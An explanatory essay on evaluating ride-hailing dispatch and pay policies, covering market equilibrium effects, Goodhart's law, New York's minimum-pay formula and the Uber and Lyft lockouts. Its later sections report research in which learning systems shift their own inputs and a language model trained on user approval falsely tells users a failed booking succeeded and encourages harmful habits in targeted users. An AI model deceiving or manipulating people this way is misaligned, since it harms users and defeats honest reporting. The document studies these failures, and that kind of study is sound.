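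The platform then has to work out what would happen if everyone's pay rose. Wager and Xu's correction is:

market-wide response = individual response ÷ (1 + R)

R is the product of two numbers. The first is the percentage by which participation rises when one worker's pay rises by 1 percent. The second is the percentage by which each worker's jobs fall when the number of workers rises by 1 percent.

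Suppose these are 2 and 0.5, so R is 1. A 1 percent raise for a single worker makes that worker 2 percent more likely to work, but a 1 percent raise for everyone brings in only 1 percent more workers, because the extra workers reduce everyone's jobs by 0.5 percent, which cancels half of the raise. If demand is high enough to keep all the workers busy, the second number is close to zero and no correction is needed.

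To use the method, the platform doesn't need to know workers' costs or predict demand, but it must know how the number of jobs per worker changes as more people work. Wager and Xu think this is realistic, since platforms run the matching themselves. In their simulation, the method started from a pay rate of 30 and soon settled near the best rate, about 17. Changing everyone's pay from day to day cost the platform much more, because it meant trying some very bad rates. A change in the weather from one day to the next can also affect profit more than the pay change does.

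However, the model assumes that workers already know how much work to expect and respond within each period. If drivers take weeks to change their hours, a test lasting a few days will underestimate even the individual response. A five-cent difference may also be too small for drivers to notice, and those who compare phones may see larger differences as unfair.

*Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (2021) similarly distinguishes a treatment's direct effect on a person from its indirect effect through market prices. The indirect effect is stronger when the treatment moves prices a lot and people's outcomes depend heavily on those prices.

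### Competing for a limited number of places

Some policies give workers priority instead of money, and only a fixed share of workers can get priority. Sahoo and Wager (2022) study such rules in *Policy Learning with Competing Agents*, using college admissions as their main example. A college admits a fixed share of applicants, who know the previous year's cut-off score and work to beat it. Their efforts raise the next cut-off, so the college needs to judge its rule by what happens once the cut-off stops changing.

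They write the value of a rule at that point as:

V_eq(β) = V(β, s(β), s(β))

β is the set of weights in the score, and s(β) is the cut-off at which the system settles. It appears twice because it is both the cut-off that people respond to and the one that the college then applies.

A platform that gave priority to the top fifth of its drivers would face the same problem. Suppose each month's cut-off is 50 points plus 0.4 times the previous month's. Starting from 70, it rises to 78, then 81.2, then 82.5, and settles at 83.3. A one-month test would measure the rule at a cut-off of 78, when some drivers had priority that they would later lose.

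To find better weights, Sahoo and Wager make small random changes to the weights and the cut-off that each person faces. They use the responses to estimate which way to move the weights, taking into account how the cut-off will shift. The method worked in simulations, including one based on American student records. But it assumes that people respond only to the last cut-off and don't consider how their behaviour will affect later ones, so it doesn't cover a driver who refuses a good job today to get better offers tomorrow.

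### Launching in some cities first

A platform can also launch a policy in some cities and delay it in others, as Lyft did with its 70 percent guarantee. This gives drivers in each city time to learn and new drivers time to join. If the platform chooses the order of cities at random, it avoids the main weakness of the Uber study.

The comparison cities should be ones that haven't launched yet. A city that launched a month ago may still be adjusting, and its falling earnings would make the next launch look better than it was. Drivers who work in two neighbouring cities can spread the effects from one to the other, so such cities should launch together.

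This design has few independent observations. Suppose a platform operates in 36 cities, launches the policy in 12, and compares them with the other 24. If hourly earnings in a typical city would drift by about 3 percent over the test for unrelated reasons, the estimated effect would be uncertain by about 2 percentage points in either direction. The test could detect a 5 percent fall in earnings but could not confirm a 1 percent gain.

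### Using reinforcement learning to evaluate a policy

The mathematics behind the dispatcher can also help to test it. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Causal Effects Evaluation in A/B Testing with a Reinforcement Learning Framework*, estimate one value function for always using the new policy and another for always using the old one. The effect of the new policy is the average difference:

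effect = average over starting states s of [ V(new; s) − V(old; s) ]

The state describes the market at a given moment. In the simulations with 40 days of ride-hailing records, it consisted of the number of requests and drivers' total time online. If a policy leaves drivers in better places, the value function counts the trips they can serve afterwards toward that policy, even if those trips happen after a switch. The method also lets a platform check the results as they arrive and stop early without raising the risk of a false positive.

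The method relies on the Markov assumption that the current state and policy are enough to predict what happens next. But a state made up of requests and hours online doesn't include what drivers believe. A thousand drivers who have just heard of a new policy look the same as a thousand who have spent two months learning to exploit it, so the method would predict the same future for both.

"Long-term" can also mean a fairly short period here. With hourly periods and a discount factor of 0.99, a dollar earned a week from now counts for about 18 cents, and a dollar earned in eight weeks counts for almost nothing. These estimators help extract more information from a switchback experiment, but they can't replace data from drivers who have had time to adjust.

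### A measurement plan

A platform can combine these methods. It could start with a two-to-four-week switchback, using periods long enough for the market to settle, and drop any policy that quickly makes matching worse. It could then launch the remaining policy in a random third of its cities for at least 12 weeks. If the market adjusts as quickly as Uber's did, this leaves about four weeks of results after the market settles. Another third of the cities could follow, while the rest keep the old policy for 24 weeks.

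Before the first launch, the platform should write down which measures it will use to judge the policy and how large a loss it will accept on each. The table lists a reasonable set of measures.

| Measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Hourly earnings over all logged-in time, for the typical worker and the lowest-paid tenth | An early gain shrinks from week to week |
| Utilization and total hours online | Hours grow faster than completed jobs |
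| Number of workers joining and leaving | Experienced workers leave while recruitment hides the loss |
| Acceptance, and cancellations after accepting | Acceptance rises only because the platform has removed picky workers |
| Customers' waits and completed jobs | Waits get shorter because fewer people are ordering |
| Platform profit | Profit rises only because workers earn less per hour |

The platform should report earnings for the lowest-paid tenth separately because an average can hide changes in who earns what. When Lyft tested its positioning bonus, drivers' total earnings stayed flat, but median hourly earnings rose by 20 cents and less experienced drivers caught up a little. The platform should also track workers who were active before the launch as a separate group, since it could otherwise mistake a change in who is working for a change in how people work.

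The test should continue past 12 weeks if the latest four-week average still differs clearly from the previous one. Some companies already run tests this long. Sigerson and colleagues report that Airbnb typically tests its pricing algorithms for four months.

If the switchback shows a gain and the city launch doesn't, the platform should look first at hours online and acceptance, since workers have had time to change both. It could then return a few randomly chosen cities to the old policy. If the new policy caused the change in workers' behaviour, that change should gradually reverse in those cities and continue in the others.

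## Choosing an objective that the policy itself can change

A 24-week launch can show whether a policy raised acceptance rates or hourly earnings, but not whether a higher figure still means an improvement, because the policy may have changed what the figure measures. Workers may have adapted to the measure, some may have left, or those who stayed may now want or need different things.

### Why an acceptance rate might rise

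Suppose a platform wants reliable pickups and judges its dispatcher by the acceptance rate. It gives priority to drivers who accept at least 85 percent of offers, so some of them accept everything and cancel the bad trips a minute later. The acceptance rate rises, but riders wait longer. This is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that people's responses can also make a prediction wrong without any deliberate manipulation.

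The acceptance rate can also rise because drivers leave. If 50 drivers accept 90 percent of their offers and another 50 accept half, the average is 70 percent. When 25 of the pickier drivers quit, the average rises to about 77 percent, even though the remaining drivers accept offers at the same rates as before.

Finally, a driver's alternatives can change. Suppose a driver has a day job that offers extra shifts at $22 an hour, and refuses trips that pay less. After months of good bonuses, the driver gives up the job and leases a car. The next-best work now pays $17 an hour, so the driver starts accepting trips that pay $18 an hour. The driver really does accept and complete more trips, but only because the alternatives are worse.

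A platform can detect the first problem by counting cancellations after acceptance, and the second by following the same drivers over time. Neither check reveals the third. To detect that, the platform would need to know about the driver's other work, and someone would have to decide whether to judge the policy by what the driver wanted before it took effect or by what the driver accepts now.

### Predicting workers or steering them

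A platform can improve its score by predicting workers better or by steering them towards behaviour that scores well. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure how far a firm can steer people:

P = sup_f (1/n) Σ_u E[ dist(z(u), z_f(u)) ]

Here z(u) is worker u's current behaviour, z_f(u) is what it would be under policy f, and dist measures the difference. The firm's power, P, is the largest average change in behaviour that any policy would cause ("sup" means roughly the maximum). If the most effective bonus scheme would change drivers' weekly hours by two on average, the platform's power over hours is 2.

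They then split the performative risk of a new policy θ into two parts:

PR(θ) = R(φ, θ) + [ R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ) ]

R(φ, θ) is the average loss of policy θ on the data produced by the old policy φ. A platform can reduce this part by learning from its records, for example by using the weather to forecast busy evenings. The part in brackets is the change in loss when workers respond to the new policy. The platform can reduce it only by steering, as the Asian company did when it gave priority to drivers who worked at midday and at night.

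A firm with little power over workers' behaviour gains little by trying to steer it. Hardt and colleagues prove that the policy trained on old data has a performative risk at most 4LP above the lowest possible, where P is the firm's power and L bounds how much the loss can change per unit change in behaviour. If P is two hours a week and each hour changes the platform's loss by at most $1.50, steering can save the platform at most $12 per driver each week.

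A platform's power to steer workers also depends on their alternatives. Suppose high status is worth $50 a week to a driver and each unwanted trip costs the driver $2. The driver would take up to 25 unwanted trips a week to keep the status. If a rival platform offers something worth $40 a week, staying is worth only $10 more than leaving, and the limit falls to five trips. The driver who gave up a day job has fewer alternatives, so steering drivers into giving up other work makes them easier to steer further.

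In the paper's model, a firm has the most power when it can tailor its rule to each person, which is another reason to care whether platforms personalize pay. Competition reduces this power, and each firm's power can fall to zero when people always choose the better of two otherwise identical firms. Ride-hailing apps aren't that interchangeable, because drivers who switch may lose status and have to learn new rules.

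In the model, with many small firms, each ends up with a policy close to a performatively stable one. If the firms collude, they can choose the performatively optimal policy, as a monopoly would. The people they steer may then be worse off, as couriers were under the optimal policy for declined orders.

### Who pays for a rule that resists gaming

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure what a rule costs the people it is meant to reward. They define its social burden as:

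B(f) = E[ lowest cost of being accepted by rule f | the person deserves acceptance ]

A proof for a broad class of costs shows that if an institution makes its rule more accurate than the one it would use without gaming, the social burden must rise.

The earlier example of a cut-off for priority shows the trade-off. The platform wants to reward drivers who would naturally accept at least 60 percent of offers, but any driver will raise their rate by up to 25 percentage points to qualify. Suppose each driver gets 100 offers a week and each extra trip costs the driver $2.

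| Cut-off | Undeserving drivers who get priority | Weekly cost to a driver who naturally accepts 60% | Weekly cost to a driver who naturally accepts 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Those who naturally accept 35–59% | $0 | $0 |
| 75% | Those who naturally accept 50–59% | $30 | $0 |
| 85% | None | $50 | $20 |

The platform makes no mistakes with the 85 percent cut-off, but that accuracy burdens the drivers it wants to reward. Milli and colleagues argue that the best choice usually lies between the two extremes and depends on the setting.

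The burden can also fall unevenly. Suppose one driver puts the cost of each extra trip at $2, and another, who feels unsafe at night, puts it at $5. If both naturally accept 60 percent of trips, the second driver's weekly cost is $45 higher than the first's with a cut-off of 75 percent and $75 higher with a cut-off of 85 percent. Milli and colleagues prove that a more accurate rule can widen the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged groups in this way, and illustrate the result with American credit scores.

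Their model counts the effort only as a loss, which is too harsh here because riders benefit when a driver accepts an extra trip. An objective that counts only correct decisions omits both the riders' gain and the drivers' loss. A platform could include both, but it would have to decide how many minutes of waiting saved for riders justify a dollar of cost to drivers, which data can't determine.

### New York's pay formula

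In New York City the roles were reversed: the city wrote the rule and the platforms adapted to it. The city's taxi regulator introduced minimum pay for Uber and Lyft drivers in 2019, after a study found that 85 percent earned less than the equivalent of the minimum wage, according to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission (2025). The original formula was:

minimum pay = (miles × rate per mile + minutes × rate per minute) ÷ utilization

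The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission divided the basic pay rates by utilization, the share of logged-in time that drivers spend with passengers, so that drivers would be paid for waiting. If utilization is 50%, a trip worth $20 at the basic rates must pay $40. The formula also gave the companies a reason to keep drivers busy. The commission expected them to do this mainly by signing up fewer drivers, but they kept adding more, according to its *Notice of Promulgation* (2025).

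The rule had a sharp threshold. If utilization across the industry was at least 53 percent in a calendar year, the formula used 58 percent for the next year; otherwise, it used the actual figure. The commission's chair explained that this margin was meant to keep small dips from leading to lockouts (Do, 2025, *Testimony of Chair and Commissioner David Do*). But a small dip below 53 percent could be very expensive. At 58 percent, the $20 trip has to pay $34.48, while at 52 percent it has to pay $38.46.

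In 2024 utilization began to fall below 53 percent. From May, Uber locked drivers out of its app when demand was low, and Lyft later did the same. If drivers log two million hours and carry passengers for 1.04 million of them, utilization is 52 percent. Blocking about 38,000 idle hours, less than 2 percent of the total, raises it to 53 percent without adding any trips. It also saves the companies $3.98 on every such trip the following year.

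Some drivers said their pay had fallen by as much as half (Bloomberg Law, *Uber Locks Out New York Drivers Mid-Shift to Lower Minimum Pay*, 2024). Bloomberg's reporters then collected reports from more than 800 drivers over WhatsApp and interviewed 118 (Online Journalism Awards, *Crowdsourcing Rideshare Driver Lockouts*). They found lockouts at nearly every hour, including peak hours (GIJN, *The Data Investigator's Toolkit*). Because drivers chose whether to send reports, their accounts are strong evidence that lockouts were common but weak evidence of what a typical driver lost.

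Uber said it had limited access "during times of low demand", according to West Hawaii Today (2024). Lyft said it had begun doing so only after Uber did, and blamed the city's pay system. Michael Reich, an economist who helped design that system, called the lockouts an effort to "game the formula", according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald (2024).

The companies had a valid objection to the formula. It used an industry average, so Lyft's idle drivers raised the pay that Uber owed, as an Uber spokesperson complained in the Press Herald. Each company therefore got only part of the benefit of keeping its own drivers busy. Lockouts also spread, because drivers shut out of one app could crowd onto the other. Still, the companies had hired the extra drivers and had already used lockouts in 2019.

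The commission passed new rules in June 2025 that raised pay by about 5 percent, according to Gothamist's *NYC bans Uber and Lyft from randomly barring drivers from working* (2025). The formula now uses fixed rates of 53.3 percent for time and 68.5 percent for distance. The commission calculated them using data from May 2023 to April 2024, the most recent 12 months without lockouts, so the manipulated records didn't affect them. It no longer updates the rates automatically and must go through public rulemaking to change them.

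Companies may still restrict a driver's access on a given day, but they must also give the driver 72 hours' notice. Once a driver has logged on, the company must keep access open for 16 hours, unless the driver commits misconduct or refuses or cancels too many trips. Each violation carries a $500 fine.

Fixing the rates removes most of the companies' incentive to hide idle drivers, but also most of their incentive to keep drivers busy. If time utilization fell to 48 percent, the time-based part of drivers' pay would be about a tenth lower per logged-in hour than the formula intends, until the commission changed the rate. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for having a rate the companies can't change by switching off the app.

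The dispute has since moved to permanent removals. In June 2026, Lyft joined Uber in suing to block a city law that they said would force them to keep dangerous drivers (BNN Bloomberg, *Lyft, Uber sue New York City to block driver retention law*, 2026). By November, Uber, Instacart and Amazon were suing over a law requiring them to be more open when they remove workers (Lebowitz, *Mamdani Administration Battling Yet Another Suit By Delivery Apps Fighting Worker Protections*, 2026). These laws also matter for the pay rule, because a company that can't lock drivers out for an afternoon may still be able to remove them permanently.

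### Learning systems that change their own inputs

Uber and Lyft chose to lock drivers out, but a learning system can come to change the data it receives without anyone choosing that. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can improve its score by learning what readers like, driving away readers who are hard to predict, or changing what readers like.

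The researchers asked when a system would exploit such an opportunity. In one test, a program repeatedly chose between cooperating and defecting. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point in that round and raised it by a full point in the next. The researchers set the program to maximize only its score in the current round, so it should always have defected.

Simple learning methods mostly did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Programs trained this way often cooperated, because the selection step favoured those that had set themselves up for a good next round. Programs trained with Q-learning, another common method, cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs, even without selection between copies.

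In a simulated news service, population-based training made predictions more accurate but also changed readers' interests more. The researchers built the simulation so that recommendations always affected readers. The result therefore shows that a training method can amplify such effects, but it doesn't show how large they are in a real service.

A dispatch company could create the same incentive by accident. Suppose it runs 20 versions of a dispatcher in 20 cities, each trained only to match the next batch well, and every quarter copies the version with the highest acceptance rate to the other cities. If one version happens to cause picky drivers to quit, the remaining drivers will accept more offers, and the company will probably copy that version. The short training horizon doesn't prevent this, because the company selects versions on effects that build up over a whole quarter.

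Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which rotates programs through different copies of the environment so that one program's investment benefits the next. It worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation. A switchback experiment has a similar effect, because if one policy drives away picky drivers, the rival policy also gets the higher acceptance rate when its turn comes. That makes switchbacks poor at measuring slow changes, but also less likely to reward a policy for causing them.

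### When the wants themselves can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the mathematics of reinforcement learning to people whose wants change. The usual objective adds up rewards over time. If the system scores each step by what the person wants at that step, the total is:

U = Σ_t R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

Here s is the situation, a is the system's action, and θt is the person's wants and beliefs at time t. (In earlier formulas, θ meant the policy's settings.) The system can raise U by serving those wants or by changing them.

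In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and rates the first one −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one +100. The total over three steps is +100, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him.

A shorter horizon would remove this incentive but can create others. Clickbait gets clicks but reduces trust over time, so only a system that looks ahead will avoid it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a weakness in each.

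| Judge each action by | Weakness |
|---|---|
| What the person wants at the time | Rewards making people easier to please |
| What the person wants at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| What the person wanted at the start | Can stop people from changing their minds, and may still change them |
| What the person would have wanted without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their wants |
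| What the person wants at the time, with all influence forbidden | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
| The immediate reaction only | Allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| One set of wants chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every set of wants the person might have, each of which must do at least as well as without the system | May also leave only doing nothing |

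These arguments rest on small invented examples, but they fit the driver who gave up a day job fairly well. An $18 trip is a success by the driver's current wants and a failure by the original ones. The last objective in the table needs a baseline, which for a dispatcher could be sending the nearest car or having no platform at all, and the choice of baseline could change the verdict.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far a system may shift someone's preferences, both in total and in any single step. When preferences can't be observed directly, it suggests comparing people's choices in a fixed situation. For example, a platform could ask the same drivers every few months which of ten standard jobs they would accept. If the lowest pay they would accept kept falling, the platform should find out why, since the cause could be its own policy or something else, such as a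 rent increase.

### Tests on language models

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn approval from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to falsely claim that the booking had worked or to talk them out of the trip.

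In a therapy setting, only some users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits. The model learned to recognize these users from their background descriptions and encouraged only them, even when they made up just 2 percent of users. Using another model to filter the training data helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often missed the problem, and an average over all users would miss it too.

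Those users were simulated, but companies also train models on real users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on "Love" reactions from users of Meta's chatbot. It sometimes penalized correct refusals, because users rarely react to a refusal with "Love". Meta combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

Designers can also change people to suit the system. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports experiments in which people learned to state preferences the way a training algorithm assumed they would. The training shifted their answers on the task they had practised, though one version had no effect on a new task. The aim was to help the algorithm learn what people really want, but the results also show that how a company asks for preferences can change the answers.

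A better system can get a worse score. In a worked example from *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026), an old and a new model draft emails, and users who get an excellent draft come back with a harder request. Both models succeed on 90 percent of routine requests, but on difficult requests the new model succeeds 70 percent of the time and the old one 30 percent. Because the new model writes more excellent drafts, it gets more difficult requests. Over two rounds, its overall success rate is 81 percent, compared with 87 percent for the old model.

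The old model would score higher in a live test, even though the new one would score higher on identical requests. Li recommends reporting which tasks people attempt as well as how often the model succeeds. The same applies to a dispatch platform, since riders who trust it more may start requesting trips that are harder to fill.

### Quitting, bargaining and suing

Some lessons from dispatch apply to any system that learns from people who respond to it. Its designers should measure results after people have adapted, track who has left, and treat every choice between versions as part of the training. They should also compare versions both on a fixed set of cases and in live use, because either method can miss differences that the other reveals.

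Other lessons depend on what drivers can do. Many can quit or switch apps, which limits a platform's power. They can also refuse bad offers together or go to regulators or the courts. In September 2026, New York won $131.5 million from DoorDash for delivery workers, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Wins Record $131.5 Million From DoorDash for Delivery Workers* (2026).

These remedies can be slow and incomplete. New York's rules on lockouts came six years after the first ones. In 2021, Britain's Supreme Court upheld a ruling that drivers are working whenever they are logged in and available, but Uber still doesn't pay for the wait between jobs, according to Binns and colleagues.

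All of them also require people to notice a loss and object to it. A locked-out driver notices at once, but the simulated user who was encouraged in a harmful habit gave the chatbot a good rating, and Bob the convert would have no complaint. When a system can change what people want, their satisfaction afterwards is weak evidence that it served them well. Its designers would need to record what people wanted before using it and compare those people with a similar group who never used it.
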